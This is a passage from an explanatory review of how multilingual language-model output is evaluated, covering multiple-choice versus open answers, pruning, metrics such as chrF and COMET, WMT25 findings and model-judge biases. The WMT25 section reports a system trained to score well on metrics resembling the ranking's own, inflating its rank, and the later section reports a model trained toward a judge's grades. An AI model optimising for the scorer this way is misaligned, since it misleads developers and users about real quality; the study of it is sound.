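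Suzgun and colleagues found that weaker chatbots depended more on the options. Without them, scores dropped by 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which had complete results in only four of the six languages, and by 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini. The largest drop they highlight for a single language is GPT-5's 32 points in Arabic, but that is a difference of eight answers on 25 questions.

Answer options can also change which languages look strongest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.7% in Hausa and 78.2% in Amharic with options, but 30.3% and 55.4% without them. Zulu was its worst language with options and its fourth best without. Across all 15 languages, the rank correlation between the published scores with and without options is only about 0.26, or 0.42 if Zulu is excluded. The open-ended scores don't give the true order of the languages either, because each language has its own questions and some may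 have more than one reasonable answer. But if users mostly ask questions without options, a developer who had only the multiple-choice scores would have worried about the wrong languages.

### What these comparisons leave out

For their open-ended version of Global-MMLU, Kyriakou and colleagues could keep only 30% of the questions (4,215 of 14,042). They first removed questions that used wording such as "which of the following", had blanks to fill in, or gave pairs of statements to judge, which left 7,415. They then had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 10 how well each remaining question could be answered on its own, and kept those that scored at least 8. A comparison between choosing an answer and writing one can therefore cover only part of such a test, probably the questions with short, definite answers.

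Qwen3-8B answered 40% of those questions correctly in English and between 22% and 27% in French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The Japanese figure is probably too low, because the judge rejected more than a third of the correct Japanese answers in a small sample checked by native speakers.

None of these open tests requires a paragraph. The expected answers are dates, names, numbers and short phrases, many of which need almost no grammar. A model could write "1427" in reply to a question in Telugu without being able to form a Telugu sentence. The studies show that picking an answer is easier than supplying even a few words of one. They can't show how much further scores would fall if models had to explain their answers in fluent Telugu, and measuring that would require someone to read the explanations.

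### Damaging a model to separate the two abilities

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's ability to choose an answer can differ from its ability to write one. They pruned Qwen3-8B, setting some of its weights (its adjustable numbers) to zero so that it would need less computing power to run. The method they used most removed half of the weights without further training. They then compared the model's results on the same questions before and after pruning.

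The questions came in three forms. In the first, the model wrote an answer with no options in the prompt. In the second, it saw four options and wrote an answer. In the third, it wrote nothing, and a program picked the option with the highest probability. Because the intact model scored so differently on the three forms, the researchers expressed each drop as a share of the most the model could have lost. The average drop was 0.21 for answers written without options, 0.10 for answers written with options, and 0.05 when the program picked the option.

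The damage varied widely by language. Open answers in English lost 1.1 percentage points, while those in Swahili lost 21.3. The researchers also took the questions that the intact model had got right in both open and multiple-choice form, and counted how many the pruned model got right only when given the options.

| Language | Share of questions that the pruned model got right only with options |
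|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

This can happen because the model always wrote the most probable next token in these tests, so it would not write the correct answer even if it ranked second. Suppose that after pruning, a model gives one wrong word a probability of 30%, another wrong word 25% and the correct word 20%. It will write the first wrong word. But if a program compares the correct word only with three other wrong words that have 1% each, the correct word will have by far the highest probability.

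This is close to what Wen and colleagues found inside the model. For the questions that the pruned model answered correctly only when given options, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. For the questions that even the intact model couldn't answer, it typically ranked 17th. When the model answered each question once, accuracy fell from 46.9% before pruning to 37.8% after. When it answered each question ten times with some randomness, the share of questions with at least one correct answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

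One worked example in the prompt restored some of the lost ability, shrinking the difference between the intact and the pruned model from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. A single example can't teach a model Swahili, so the pruned model must still have had most of what it needed. The example may have shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted. In Bengali and Telugu, however, ten random attempts recovered only 12% of the failures, compared with 59% in Swahili, so more of the ability may really have been lost in those languages.

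The result doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen models smaller than 8B, pruning reduced the multiple-choice scores at least as much as the open ones. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini behaved like the larger Qwen models, even though Phi-3-mini is small, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Removing half the weights is drastic, and milder compression might do much less harm.

Still, ordinary testing could have missed the 21-point loss in Swahili. It is convenient to check a compressed model with open questions in English and multiple-choice questions in the other languages. A developer who did so here would have seen the open English score drop by about one point and the average multiple-choice score by about three, from 90.0% to 86.8%. Both drops would have looked acceptable.

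### What a multiple-choice score can support

Belebele is a reading test, so it can support the claim that a model understands written Khmer. INCLUDE can support the claim that a model can answer Greek exam questions. But it is a mistake to present either as evidence that the model can write Khmer or Greek.

Some researchers test comprehension without requiring a model to write in the language being tested. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages and had them always answer in English. They point out that if a model had to answer in the article's language, a poor answer could come from failing to understand the article or from failing to express the answer. When all answers are in English, only the language the model has to understand varies.

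They scored the more demanding questions by F1, which measures word overlap. The average score was 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.395 when it was in Portuguese. The average across the other 16 languages, most of which have less data, was only 0.016 lower than for Portuguese, and the models did better with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones. Languages with fewer resources still tended to have larger losses (the rank correlation between resource class and loss was −0.59).

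The size of these losses is hard to interpret because the F1 scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings of the answers, and the raters agreed poorly with each other. When people compared two answers side by side and had a preference, they chose the one based on the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time. Taken at face value, the results are encouraging about models' ability to read, but a model could get the same results without being able to write any of the 17 languages other than English.

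A very low multiple-choice score is better evidence about a model's writing than a high one. A model that is close to guessing has probably not understood the questions, and a model that can't read a language is unlikely to write it well. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 31.3% in the African languages of *Afri-MCQA* with answer options and 2.7% without them. But a high score doesn't show that a model can write well. Gemma 3n 2B scored 40.5% with options, well above chance, and only 1.8% without them.

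Even a low score in a language can have causes other than weakness in that language. Suzgun and colleagues found that all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. They attribute this mostly to search, because the chatbots often relied on English sources whose details differed from those in the Hindi article. Three model judges sorted the 1,497 errors across all languages by cause. More than 70% came from finding no relevant source or the wrong one, and only 3.3% came from misreading the right one. A developer who assumed the low Hindi scores were due to poor Hindi would try to fix the wrong part of the system.

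Multiple-choice scores may also give a rough ranking of models that differ a lot. The six news chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever judge did the grading. They ranged from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to some of the strongest available at the time. For the seven models on *Afri-MCQA*, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and open scores in African languages is 0.79. It falls to 0.66 without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was far ahead on both, and several of the other six models' open scores are almost tied.

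These correlations are compatible with the −0.26 for INCLUDE. Newer and larger models tend to be better at reading, recalling facts and writing, so almost any test will rank a very strong model above a very weak one. Skorobogat and colleagues likewise note that scores across successive generations of models can appear to follow progress in languages because everything improves together. When they removed most of that shared variation by choosing models of similar standing, the agreement disappeared. The two sets of figures also compare multiple choice with different measures, short factual answers in one case and users' votes in the other.

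The source of the questions may also affect how well the scores match people's opinions. Wu and colleagues found that translated tests agreed with human ratings less well than tests written locally. By that standard, INCLUDE should be one of the better tests. Still, someone choosing between two leading models for a Korean customer service desk would learn little from a difference of a few points on INCLUDE, and would do better to have Korean speakers read some of the models' replies.

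## Can a similarity score replace a reader?

Testers who have no fluent reader often use a formula to compare a model's writing with a reference text. Most of the evidence on these formulas comes from machine translation, where a reference is easy to define and researchers have compared automatic scores with human ratings for years.

### Shared characters and words

The F1 score in the flag example counts whole words. BLEU, a formula that translation researchers have used since 2002, counts words and short sequences of words. Both penalize languages with many word endings, because a word with one wrong letter counts as completely wrong.

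**chrF** counts sequences of characters instead. A program removes the spaces and lists every sequence of one character, two characters and so on up to six. Precision is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. The program averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, then combines them:

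chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision, so leaving something out costs more than adding something.

Suppose the reference is the Finnish sentence "Asun Helsingissä" ("I live in Helsinki") and the model writes "Asun Helsingistä", which has the wrong case ending and means roughly "I live from Helsinki". Ignoring the space, each sentence has 15 characters, and the two differ in one. They share 14 of 15 single characters, 12 of 14 pairs and 11 of 13 triples. For sequences of four, five and six characters, they share 10 of 12, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10. P and R both average 0.85, so chrF is also 0.85. The table adds two other possible outputs.

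| Output | Meaning | Word F1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asun Helsingistä | "I live from Helsinki" | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| En asu Helsingissä | "I don't live in Helsinki" | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Kotini on Helsingissä | "My home is in Helsinki" | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The wrong ending lowers the score only slightly, which is reasonable, since a reader would still understand the sentence. But the correct paraphrase scores no higher than the sentence with the opposite meaning.

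chrF is easy to standardise because it has no trained parts. Anyone with the same reference and settings gets the same number. The formula requires no knowledge of Finnish, because the person who wrote the reference has already supplied it. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't even need a program to divide Chinese or Japanese text into words.

### Distances between vectors

A paraphrase should do better if the program compares meanings. An encoder, a model that turns text into vectors (embeddings), makes this possible. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

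cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore, a common metric of this type, matches each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference and combines the similarities into an F1 score.

With a multilingual model, the two texts being compared can be in different languages. The sentence-matching test by Kargaran and colleagues works this way and requires no writing. It is easy to run the same way in every language that has translations of the sentences. A good result suggests that the model represents a Swahili sentence and its English translation similarly, but not that it could have written the Swahili sentence.

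A similarity score for written output means little if the encoder hasn't learned the language, but the encoder returns one anyway, without a warning. Awkward prose can also score high. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) reports similarity scores of 0.89 to 0.94 for all six models that wrote its customer-service dialogues, although Estonian speakers found the Estonian ones unnatural.

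### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET and MetricX learn from translations that people have scored. COMET-22 turns the source text, the translation and the reference into vectors and predicts the score a person would give. Its developers trained it mainly on ratings from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, and learns from WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Some trained metrics, such as CometKiwi, need no reference and compare the translation with the source.

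A tester can standardise these metrics by fixing the version. Unlike chrF, however, they depend on a model that has learned the language and has learned from human ratings which faults people mind. Few languages have many such ratings.

### What the automatic ranking missed

The 2025 round of WMT (WMT25) was a large test of these metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 translation systems, many of them general language models. They combined five automatic scores, three from trained metrics and two from model judges, into a ranking called AutoRank, in which 1 is best, and used it to decide which systems people should rate. For most languages, the raters then marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100.

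For English to Egyptian Arabic, the two results hardly resemble each other.

| System | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the combined ranking and the human ratings is about −0.27 across all 18 systems that people rated for Egyptian Arabic. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety shared by Arabic-speaking countries, instead of Egyptian. Such a translation can be grammatical and keep all the content, so a metric with no information about the requested variety has no basis for marking it down. The prompts for the two model judges named the target language, but this wasn't enough to correct the combined ranking.

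Shy-hunyuan-MT had a further advantage because its developers had trained it to score well on a version of COMET and on a model judge, both similar to the metrics in AutoRank. It ranked first on AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. It was a good system in several languages, and human evaluators ranked it second for Russian and Czech, but the metrics exaggerated its lead. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned of a possible bias towards systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

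Serbian is a less clear case. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, a companion paper by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), says that DeepSeek V3 did much worse in Serbian than the automatic ranking showed. But in the full translation results, AutoRank placed it tenth of the 18 rated systems and people placed it eighth. That ranking reflected its weakness, even if it didn't show how large the gap was.

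The stronger evidence on Serbian concerns individual passages. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested whether metrics could identify disastrous translations, those that a rater had scored below 10. They chose the cut-off that worked best for each metric, then calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that were disastrous with the share of disastrous passages that were flagged. They did the same for a second human rater and for a control metric that received only the English source.

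| Target language | Second rater | chrF | COMET-22 | MetricX-25 with reference | Source-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 80% | 79% | 79% | 76% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 86% | 17% | 42% | 51% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 36% | 30% | 47% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 41% | 44% | 44% | 26% |

The metrics nearly matched the second rater in Icelandic but fell far behind in the three languages where systems often used the wrong variety, language or script. In Egyptian Arabic, chrF got 80%, only four percentage points more than a metric that never received the translation.

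chrF's result in Serbian is surprising, because a text in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Uneven human scoring may be part of the reason. A translation researcher who re-examined the Serbian ratings found passages where raters had marked every word as an error just for being in Latin script, yet given scores anywhere from 10 to 90.

### Old formulas and new metrics

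Lavie and colleagues also measured how often each metric put two systems in the same order as people did, giving more weight to clear differences. Random ordering would score about 0.5. They repeated the calculation without the systems that developers had probably tuned to metrics, and separately compared translations of the same passage. The averages cover 14 language pairs with references.

| Metric | Ranking all systems | Without tuned systems | Single passages |
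|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |

Trained metrics had usually won in recent years. Tuning explains most of COMET-22's deficit in ranking systems. Other possible causes are the longer and harder passages and the wider range of languages, but the organisers say they don't yet fully understand the result. GPT-4.1, the best model judge, scored 0.849 at ranking systems, higher than any metric in the table. None of the metrics was good enough on single passages to replace someone reading the translation.

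chrF's good showing depends on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the human reference beat every system with three in which people ranked it well below the best systems. chrF's agreement with people was 0.152 lower in the second group, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower.

A statistically significant improvement in chrF may also be too small for readers to notice. If two systems differ by about 0.7 chrF points out of 100, there is an 80% chance that the difference in chrF is statistically significant. The gap has to be about 2.8 points for the same chance that people's ratings of the two systems differ significantly.

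WMT continued both tasks in 2026, with a new emphasis on metrics that evaluate a translation in its context (WMT, 2026). The findings paper is listed in the references of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If that is right, good evaluation may be getting cheaper, though an average over many language pairs can hide failures like the one in Egyptian Arabic.

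### Languages with few ratings

For Bhojpuri, an Indian language, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, Kocmi and colleagues based AutoRank only on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts single words and pairs of words. They left out the trained metrics and model judges because nobody had established that these were reliable for the two languages.

Comparison with a real Bhojpuri text worked well. The rank correlation between chrF++ and the human scores of the 18 rated systems is about 0.83. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the automatic ranking put first everywhere else, came second to last among them, and people gave it 1.7 out of 100. The usual metrics might have missed this failure, though that can't be confirmed without their scores for Bhojpuri.

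In Maasai, the same correlation is only about 0.28, and it is hard to know whether to trust the similarity score or the raters. Systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, and the raters gave the best one 9.8. But they gave the professional human translation only 9.6, and they agreed poorly with each other, with a correlation of 0.17 on the passages they all rated. Either the reference translation was bad, which makes similarity to it of little use, or the ratings were bad, which means they can't be used to check the similarity score.

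Even with sound references, scores may not be comparable between languages. In *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) had models turn lists of facts about a company or person into short texts in English, Irish, Welsh, Maltese and Breton. Their best method for Irish, Welsh and Maltese was to have GPT-3.5 write in English, then run the result through Google Translate. People rated these texts for fluency alongside human-written ones.

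| Language | BLEU | chrF++ | Fluency of model's text | Fluency of human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 | 0.69 | 4.50 | 4.28 |
| Welsh | 25.1 | 0.55 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| Maltese | 21.3 | 0.52 | 4.06 | 4.27 |
| Irish | 20.4 | 0.51 | 3.83 | 4.07 |

BLEU fell by half or more outside English, although the model's texts did not differ statistically significantly in fluency from the human ones in any of these languages. chrF++ fell much less, and Lorandi and Belz found no comparable drop in BERTScore or COMET. The failure is therefore a problem of BLEU, not of overlap scores in general. The results for Breton include no human ratings.

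Lorandi and Belz suggest two causes. One is that BLEU needs matching word sequences, and the other is that GPT-3.5 had probably seen the English reference texts in training but not the others. If the second explanation is right, the English score is too high rather than the Welsh score too low. BLEU was still useful within each language. In Welsh, Maltese and Irish, the set-up in the table beat its closest rival on both BLEU and average fluency. A tester could have used BLEU to choose the better Welsh system, but not to conclude that the system wrote Welsh half as well as English.

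### Using English references

Many languages have no reference texts for most tasks. *Cross-lingual Evaluation of Multilingual Text Generation* (Chollampatt, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need them. To test how well a model summarises a Swahili news article in Swahili, for example, the method translates the article into English, and a model that is good at the task in English summarises the translation. The model being tested summarises the original in Swahili. A cross-lingual metric then compares the two summaries.

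The researchers used this method to test models in over 90 languages without paying anyone to write references. In four languages, they compared its results on news summaries with ROUGE, an overlap score based on references in the same language, and found a high correlation. This supports using the English reference in place of a local one, but it doesn't show that the scores match readers' judgments, because ROUGE is also a similarity score. The result is also weak evidence for the other 86 or more languages, where both the translation and the cross-lingual metric may be worse.

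A model might also get a good score by replying in English, since its output would closely resemble the reference. Kocmi and colleagues tested a related risk with CometKiwi-XL, a metric that compares a translation with its source. Untranslated source text scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.55 for human translations, so the metric penalized copying. Other cross-lingual metrics may behave differently, and checking the output language separately takes almost no effort.

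### Kept content and natural prose

A high similarity score is reasonable evidence that a translation or summary has kept the content of the original, if the metric works in that language. Naturalness is harder to capture because natural writing often departs from the wording of the source. The researcher who re-examined the Serbian translations marked passages that kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at 5.67% of its words, compared with about 3.5% for the top system, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GemTrans also made many errors, especially in grammatical agreement. This was one person's reading of 40 documents, but it shows how a single score can hide the difference between correct and idiomatic writing.

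Removing the reference doesn't necessarily help. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that scores translations from the source alone. The judge tended to rank machine translations corrected by people above translations people had written from scratch. The corrected versions may have been more polished. Its developers also consider the possibility that the judge scores text that follows the source's structure leniently and penalises freer translations. If so, it would favour the "translationese" that native speakers complain about.

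Open-ended writing often has no suitable reference text to compare it with. One WMT25 prompt asked for a news article about the opening of a shopping complex. Two good articles could describe different invented shops, quote different people and have hardly a sentence in common. A low similarity score between them would not mean that either was bad, so Kocmi and colleagues had people rate the replies for naturalness, coherence and how well they followed the instructions.

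## What must a model judge know about the language it grades?

A tester sets up a model judge by writing a prompt. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) describes a typical prompt with three parts. The first gives the model its role, such as deciding whether answers to questions in a named language are correct. The second lists the criteria, with an instruction to ignore the length of the answer. The third sets the format of the reply, here a short justification followed by "correct" or "incorrect". The source passage, the question and the answer to be graded follow these instructions. For some tasks the tester adds a reference answer.

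A model judge's instructions are usually in English, and only the name of the language being graded changes. In *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), the judges also explained their verdicts in English. An English-speaking tester can therefore read the instructions and the explanations, but not the text being graded.

A judge can grade one text at a time or compare two. Individual grades measure how good the texts are, so they can support a claim about a model's Swahili, such as "78% of the replies are acceptable". A pairwise comparison shows only which text is better, even if both are bad. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods by showing judges a pair of replies and asking them to grade each one. GPT-4.1's grades matched people's preferences on 59.2% of pairs with this method, compared with 41.7% when it graded one reply at a time.

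The criteria are usually a rubric, which describes what each grade means. This is a shortened version of the *MENLO* rubric for fluency, one of four qualities that people graded for the paper in 47 language varieties.

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 1, major failure | hard to understand, many errors, words misused or taken from the wrong regional variety |
| 2, minor failure | understandable in parts, some grammatical errors, awkward sentences |
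| 3, pass | understandable, no major errors, but plain and without nuance |
| 4, good | grammatically correct, words used accurately, varied sentences |
| 5, excellent | fluent and natural, well-chosen words, nothing unclear or redundant |

The rubric requires natural writing but can't define what is natural in each of 47 varieties, so the judge has to know that already. A correct text that sounds translated should get a 4 at most, but a judge that doesn't notice the problem may give it a 5. Judges may also not follow the rubric closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, concludes that they often use cues in the text to imitate grading instead of applying the criteria as rules.

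### Biases first found in English

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) named three biases that researchers still test for. **Position bias** is a preference for a text because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers, most judges favoured the first. **Verbosity bias** is a preference for longer texts even when they are no better. **Self-enhancement bias** is a judge's preference for its own output, though the researchers had too little data to tell whether judges had it.

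Those tests were in English. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found all three biases in newer judges that can also process images, and length affected these judges more than position did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

Testers can control position bias in any language by running each comparison in both orders. Length bias is harder to control, because a longer answer may be more complete. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* argues that such biases are likely to grow as the judge's command of the language weakens. This is plausible, since a judge that can't assess the quality of two Swahili replies can still detect which one is longer.

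### What each criterion requires

To decide whether a reply **answers the question**, a judge has to understand both. This is roughly the ability that Belebele tests, and strong models have it in many languages, but weaker judges can fail even at this. Son and colleagues made bad versions of Belebele's reading exercises by mixing passages, questions and options from different exercises. Prometheus 2, an open model trained as a judge, scored one bad version 1 out of 5 in English because the passage and question were unrelated, but scored it 5 in Amharic and praised the passage for supporting "the clear question".

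**Checking facts** also takes knowledge of the subject, which may have little to do with the language. A judge that knows the boiling point of water can check it in Khmer, but it may not know how people in a Cambodian town prepare for a festival. Whitehouse and colleagues found that judges did worst on local facts. On a scale where 100 means a judge always gives the same grade as people, Qwen3-4B scored 22.5 for local facts, 32.2 for fluency and 43.1 for general tone.

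**Noticing grammatical errors** requires knowledge that understanding a text often does not. A reader can understand that the Finnish sentence "Asun Helsingistä" is meant to say "I live in Helsinki" without noticing that its case ending means "from". Son and colleagues tested knowledge of form more directly by having judges assess answers about rhymes, words that sound alike and alphabetical order. The judges' average accuracy was 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English. Their accuracy on maths solutions was no lower, partly because the wrong solutions in those languages were easier to spot.

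A phrase translated from English may contain no errors. The Estonian speakers who read Chung and Freienthal's customer-service dialogues found them logically coherent but too formal, and compared the writer to an upper-intermediate learner. A model judge can notice such problems only if it knows what an Estonian would have written instead.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether GPT-4o prefers machine-translated text to human-written text. They took 200 human-written texts from Belebele in each of 30 languages and made a second version of each by machine-translating it into another language and back. GPT-4o compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose the machine version both times. This was rare in languages with plenty of data but much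 more common in low-resource languages. Because Belebele's texts outside English are themselves translations, the experiment shows only that GPT-4o can prefer a machine's wording to a careful translator's.

A model judge must know how the requested dialect differs from neighbouring varieties and count use of the wrong one as a fault. A judge that checks only for good Arabic will pass a formal text when the user asked for Egyptian. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* advises testers who have references to run chrF alongside the judge to catch the wrong variety. But chrF was poor at identifying disastrous Serbian translations at WMT25, so it is at best a partial safeguard.

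### When the judge and the writer have the same gaps

A tester who needs a judge for a low-resource language will look for the model that is best at that language. That model is often one of those being tested, or a closely related one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 studies that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. GPT models served as judges in 26 of them and were the only judges in 10. According to the survey, this overlap is worst in languages that few models cover, because few models can fill either role.

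A judge may favour its own style, which testers can reduce by choosing a judge from a different family than the model it grades. It may also miss errors that it would have made itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes how a GPT judge can give high scores to GPT-written clinical text containing errors that neither model can reliably identify.

A judge from another company may not solve the second problem, because both companies probably trained their models on much of the same text. If most of the available writing in a language is scripture and Wikipedia articles, neither model will have learned how people write to a friend, so the second judge may miss the same faults as the first.

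### How a lenient judge hides a difference

A simple model shows what missed errors do to a test score. Suppose that each text is either good or bad in the opinion of native speakers, and that a share q of a model's texts are good. The judge passes a good text with probability s (its sensitivity) and rejects a bad one with probability r (its specificity). It therefore passes a bad text with probability 1 − r, and the expected share of texts that pass is:

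p = s·q + (1 − r)(1 − q)

Rearranging the terms gives:

p = (1 − r) + (s + r − 1)·q

If a judge passes a share s of good texts and rejects a share r of bad ones, a model whose texts are all bad gets a pass rate of 1 − r. The pass rate rises by s + r − 1 percentage points for each percentage point of texts that are good. A judge that passes everything has s = 1 and r = 0, so every model gets 100%. Epidemiologists have long used this relationship to correct for errors in medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

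A judge that knows English well might pass 95% of good texts (s = 0.95) and reject 90% of bad ones (r = 0.90). If 80% of a model's English texts are good, the judge passes 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 78%. In a language it knows poorly, the same judge might pass 90% of good texts (s = 0.90) but reject only 40% of bad ones (r = 0.40). If only 60% of the model's texts in that language are good, the judge passes 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40, which is also 78%. These rates are invented, but the same formula works for any others.

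| Texts that are really good | Pass rate in English | Pass rate in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% | 84% |
| 60% | 61% | 78% |
| 40% | 44% | 72% |
| 0% | 10% | 60% |

A developer who saw 78% in both languages could conclude that the model writes them equally well, although it produces twice as many bad texts in one as in the other. The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If 60% of one model's texts are good and 40% of another's, the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 6 in the second language, because s + r − 1 is 0.30 there, and to 17 in English.

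Testing more texts helps tell the two models apart, but it does not correct the 78%. To distinguish the models at the usual 95% level, a tester would need about six times as many texts as for the same true gap in English. To correct the 78%, the tester has to estimate s and r from texts that people have also graded.

Some evidence suggests that r falls faster than s. An earlier paper, also called *Judging the Judges* (2024), found that the ability to reject wrong answers dropped quickly in weaker judges, while recognising correct ones was generally easier. Son and colleagues found a more mixed pattern across 122 languages. In languages with less data, judges gave bad reading exercises higher scores and good ones lower scores. If a judge mainly rejects good texts in an unfamiliar language, the model looks worse than it is. With s = 0.70 and r = 0.80, for example, a model whose texts are good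 80% of the time gets a pass rate of only 60%.

Uniformly high scores are therefore hard to interpret. *IndicTalk* (2026) reports grades from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, for 500 conversations in each of 18 Indic language varieties. Both gave most varieties an average above 4 out of 5 for overall quality. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the conversations are good in all of these varieties or the judges are missing faults in some.

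The model also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that comparisons can become biased when the rates differ, which could happen if the judge shares gaps with one of the models. Suppose two models each write good texts 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of good texts from either. If it rejects 40% of the bad texts from the model that shares its gaps but 70% of those from the other, their pass rates will be 78% and 66%, a 12-point difference between equally good models.

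A model judge can similarly exaggerate an improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write replies that a model judge would grade highly. In ten languages with relatively plentiful data, the replies improved by 0.86 points on the five-point scale according to a second judge, trained on the same human ratings as the first, but by only 0.36 points according to people. The researchers suspect that judges reward exaggerated imitations of native style.

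### Whether judging is easier than writing

A judge may not need to write a language well to grade it. Many people can tell that a translation has left out a sentence without being able to translate it. In the pruning experiment by Wen and colleagues, a damaged model often failed to write an answer that it could still pick from four options. A judge might likewise recognise a better sentence that it would not have written.

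*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of translations in five languages. Its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or higher, even in Khmer and Javanese, and adding a reference translation made little difference. However, a translation judge has the source text, so much of its task is checking whether the meaning is the same.

The argument is strongest for criteria that a judge can check against something else, such as whether a reply follows the instructions, keeps the content of a source or reaches the right number. It also holds for obvious faults, like a reply in the wrong language. For local facts, the judge's writing ability matters less than whether it knows the facts or can look them up.

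The argument holds only partly for grammar. A judge may recognise a wrong word ending that it would sometimes write itself, but not if it has rarely seen the right one. An overall grade also may not show whether the judge found the error. *JuICE* (2026) therefore compares model judges with people who marked the exact words containing linguistic or cultural errors in long replies.

The argument is weakest for naturalness and for dialects with little written text. A model writes a literal translation of an English phrase because it assigns those words a high probability, and it may find them just as acceptable when grading. Consistent with this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the machine versions GPT-4o preferred tended to be easier to predict from an English translation than the human versions. The correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference, but it suggests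 that a judge can rate English-like phrasing too highly.

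## How well do model judges agree with native speakers?

Researchers check a model judge by giving people the same texts and instructions, then comparing the ratings. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches people's ranking, and instance-level agreement is how closely its ratings of single texts match theirs. A judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on single texts.

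### Early results with GPT-4

For *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) collected over 20,000 human judgments of documents, continuations and summaries in nine languages. An application built on GPT-4 had produced the texts, so GPT-4 was grading its own writing when it served as the judge. In English, it gave the same rating as the majority of the three human raters 97% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 98% of the time. In Japanese, the figures were 78% and 91%. All nine languages are in Joshi and colleagues' top two resource classes, so lack of data can't easily explain the drop.

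These percentages make the judge look better than it is, because most of the human ratings fell on one or two grades. A judge that always gave the most common grade would also have agreed often. GPT-4 did lean towards high scores.

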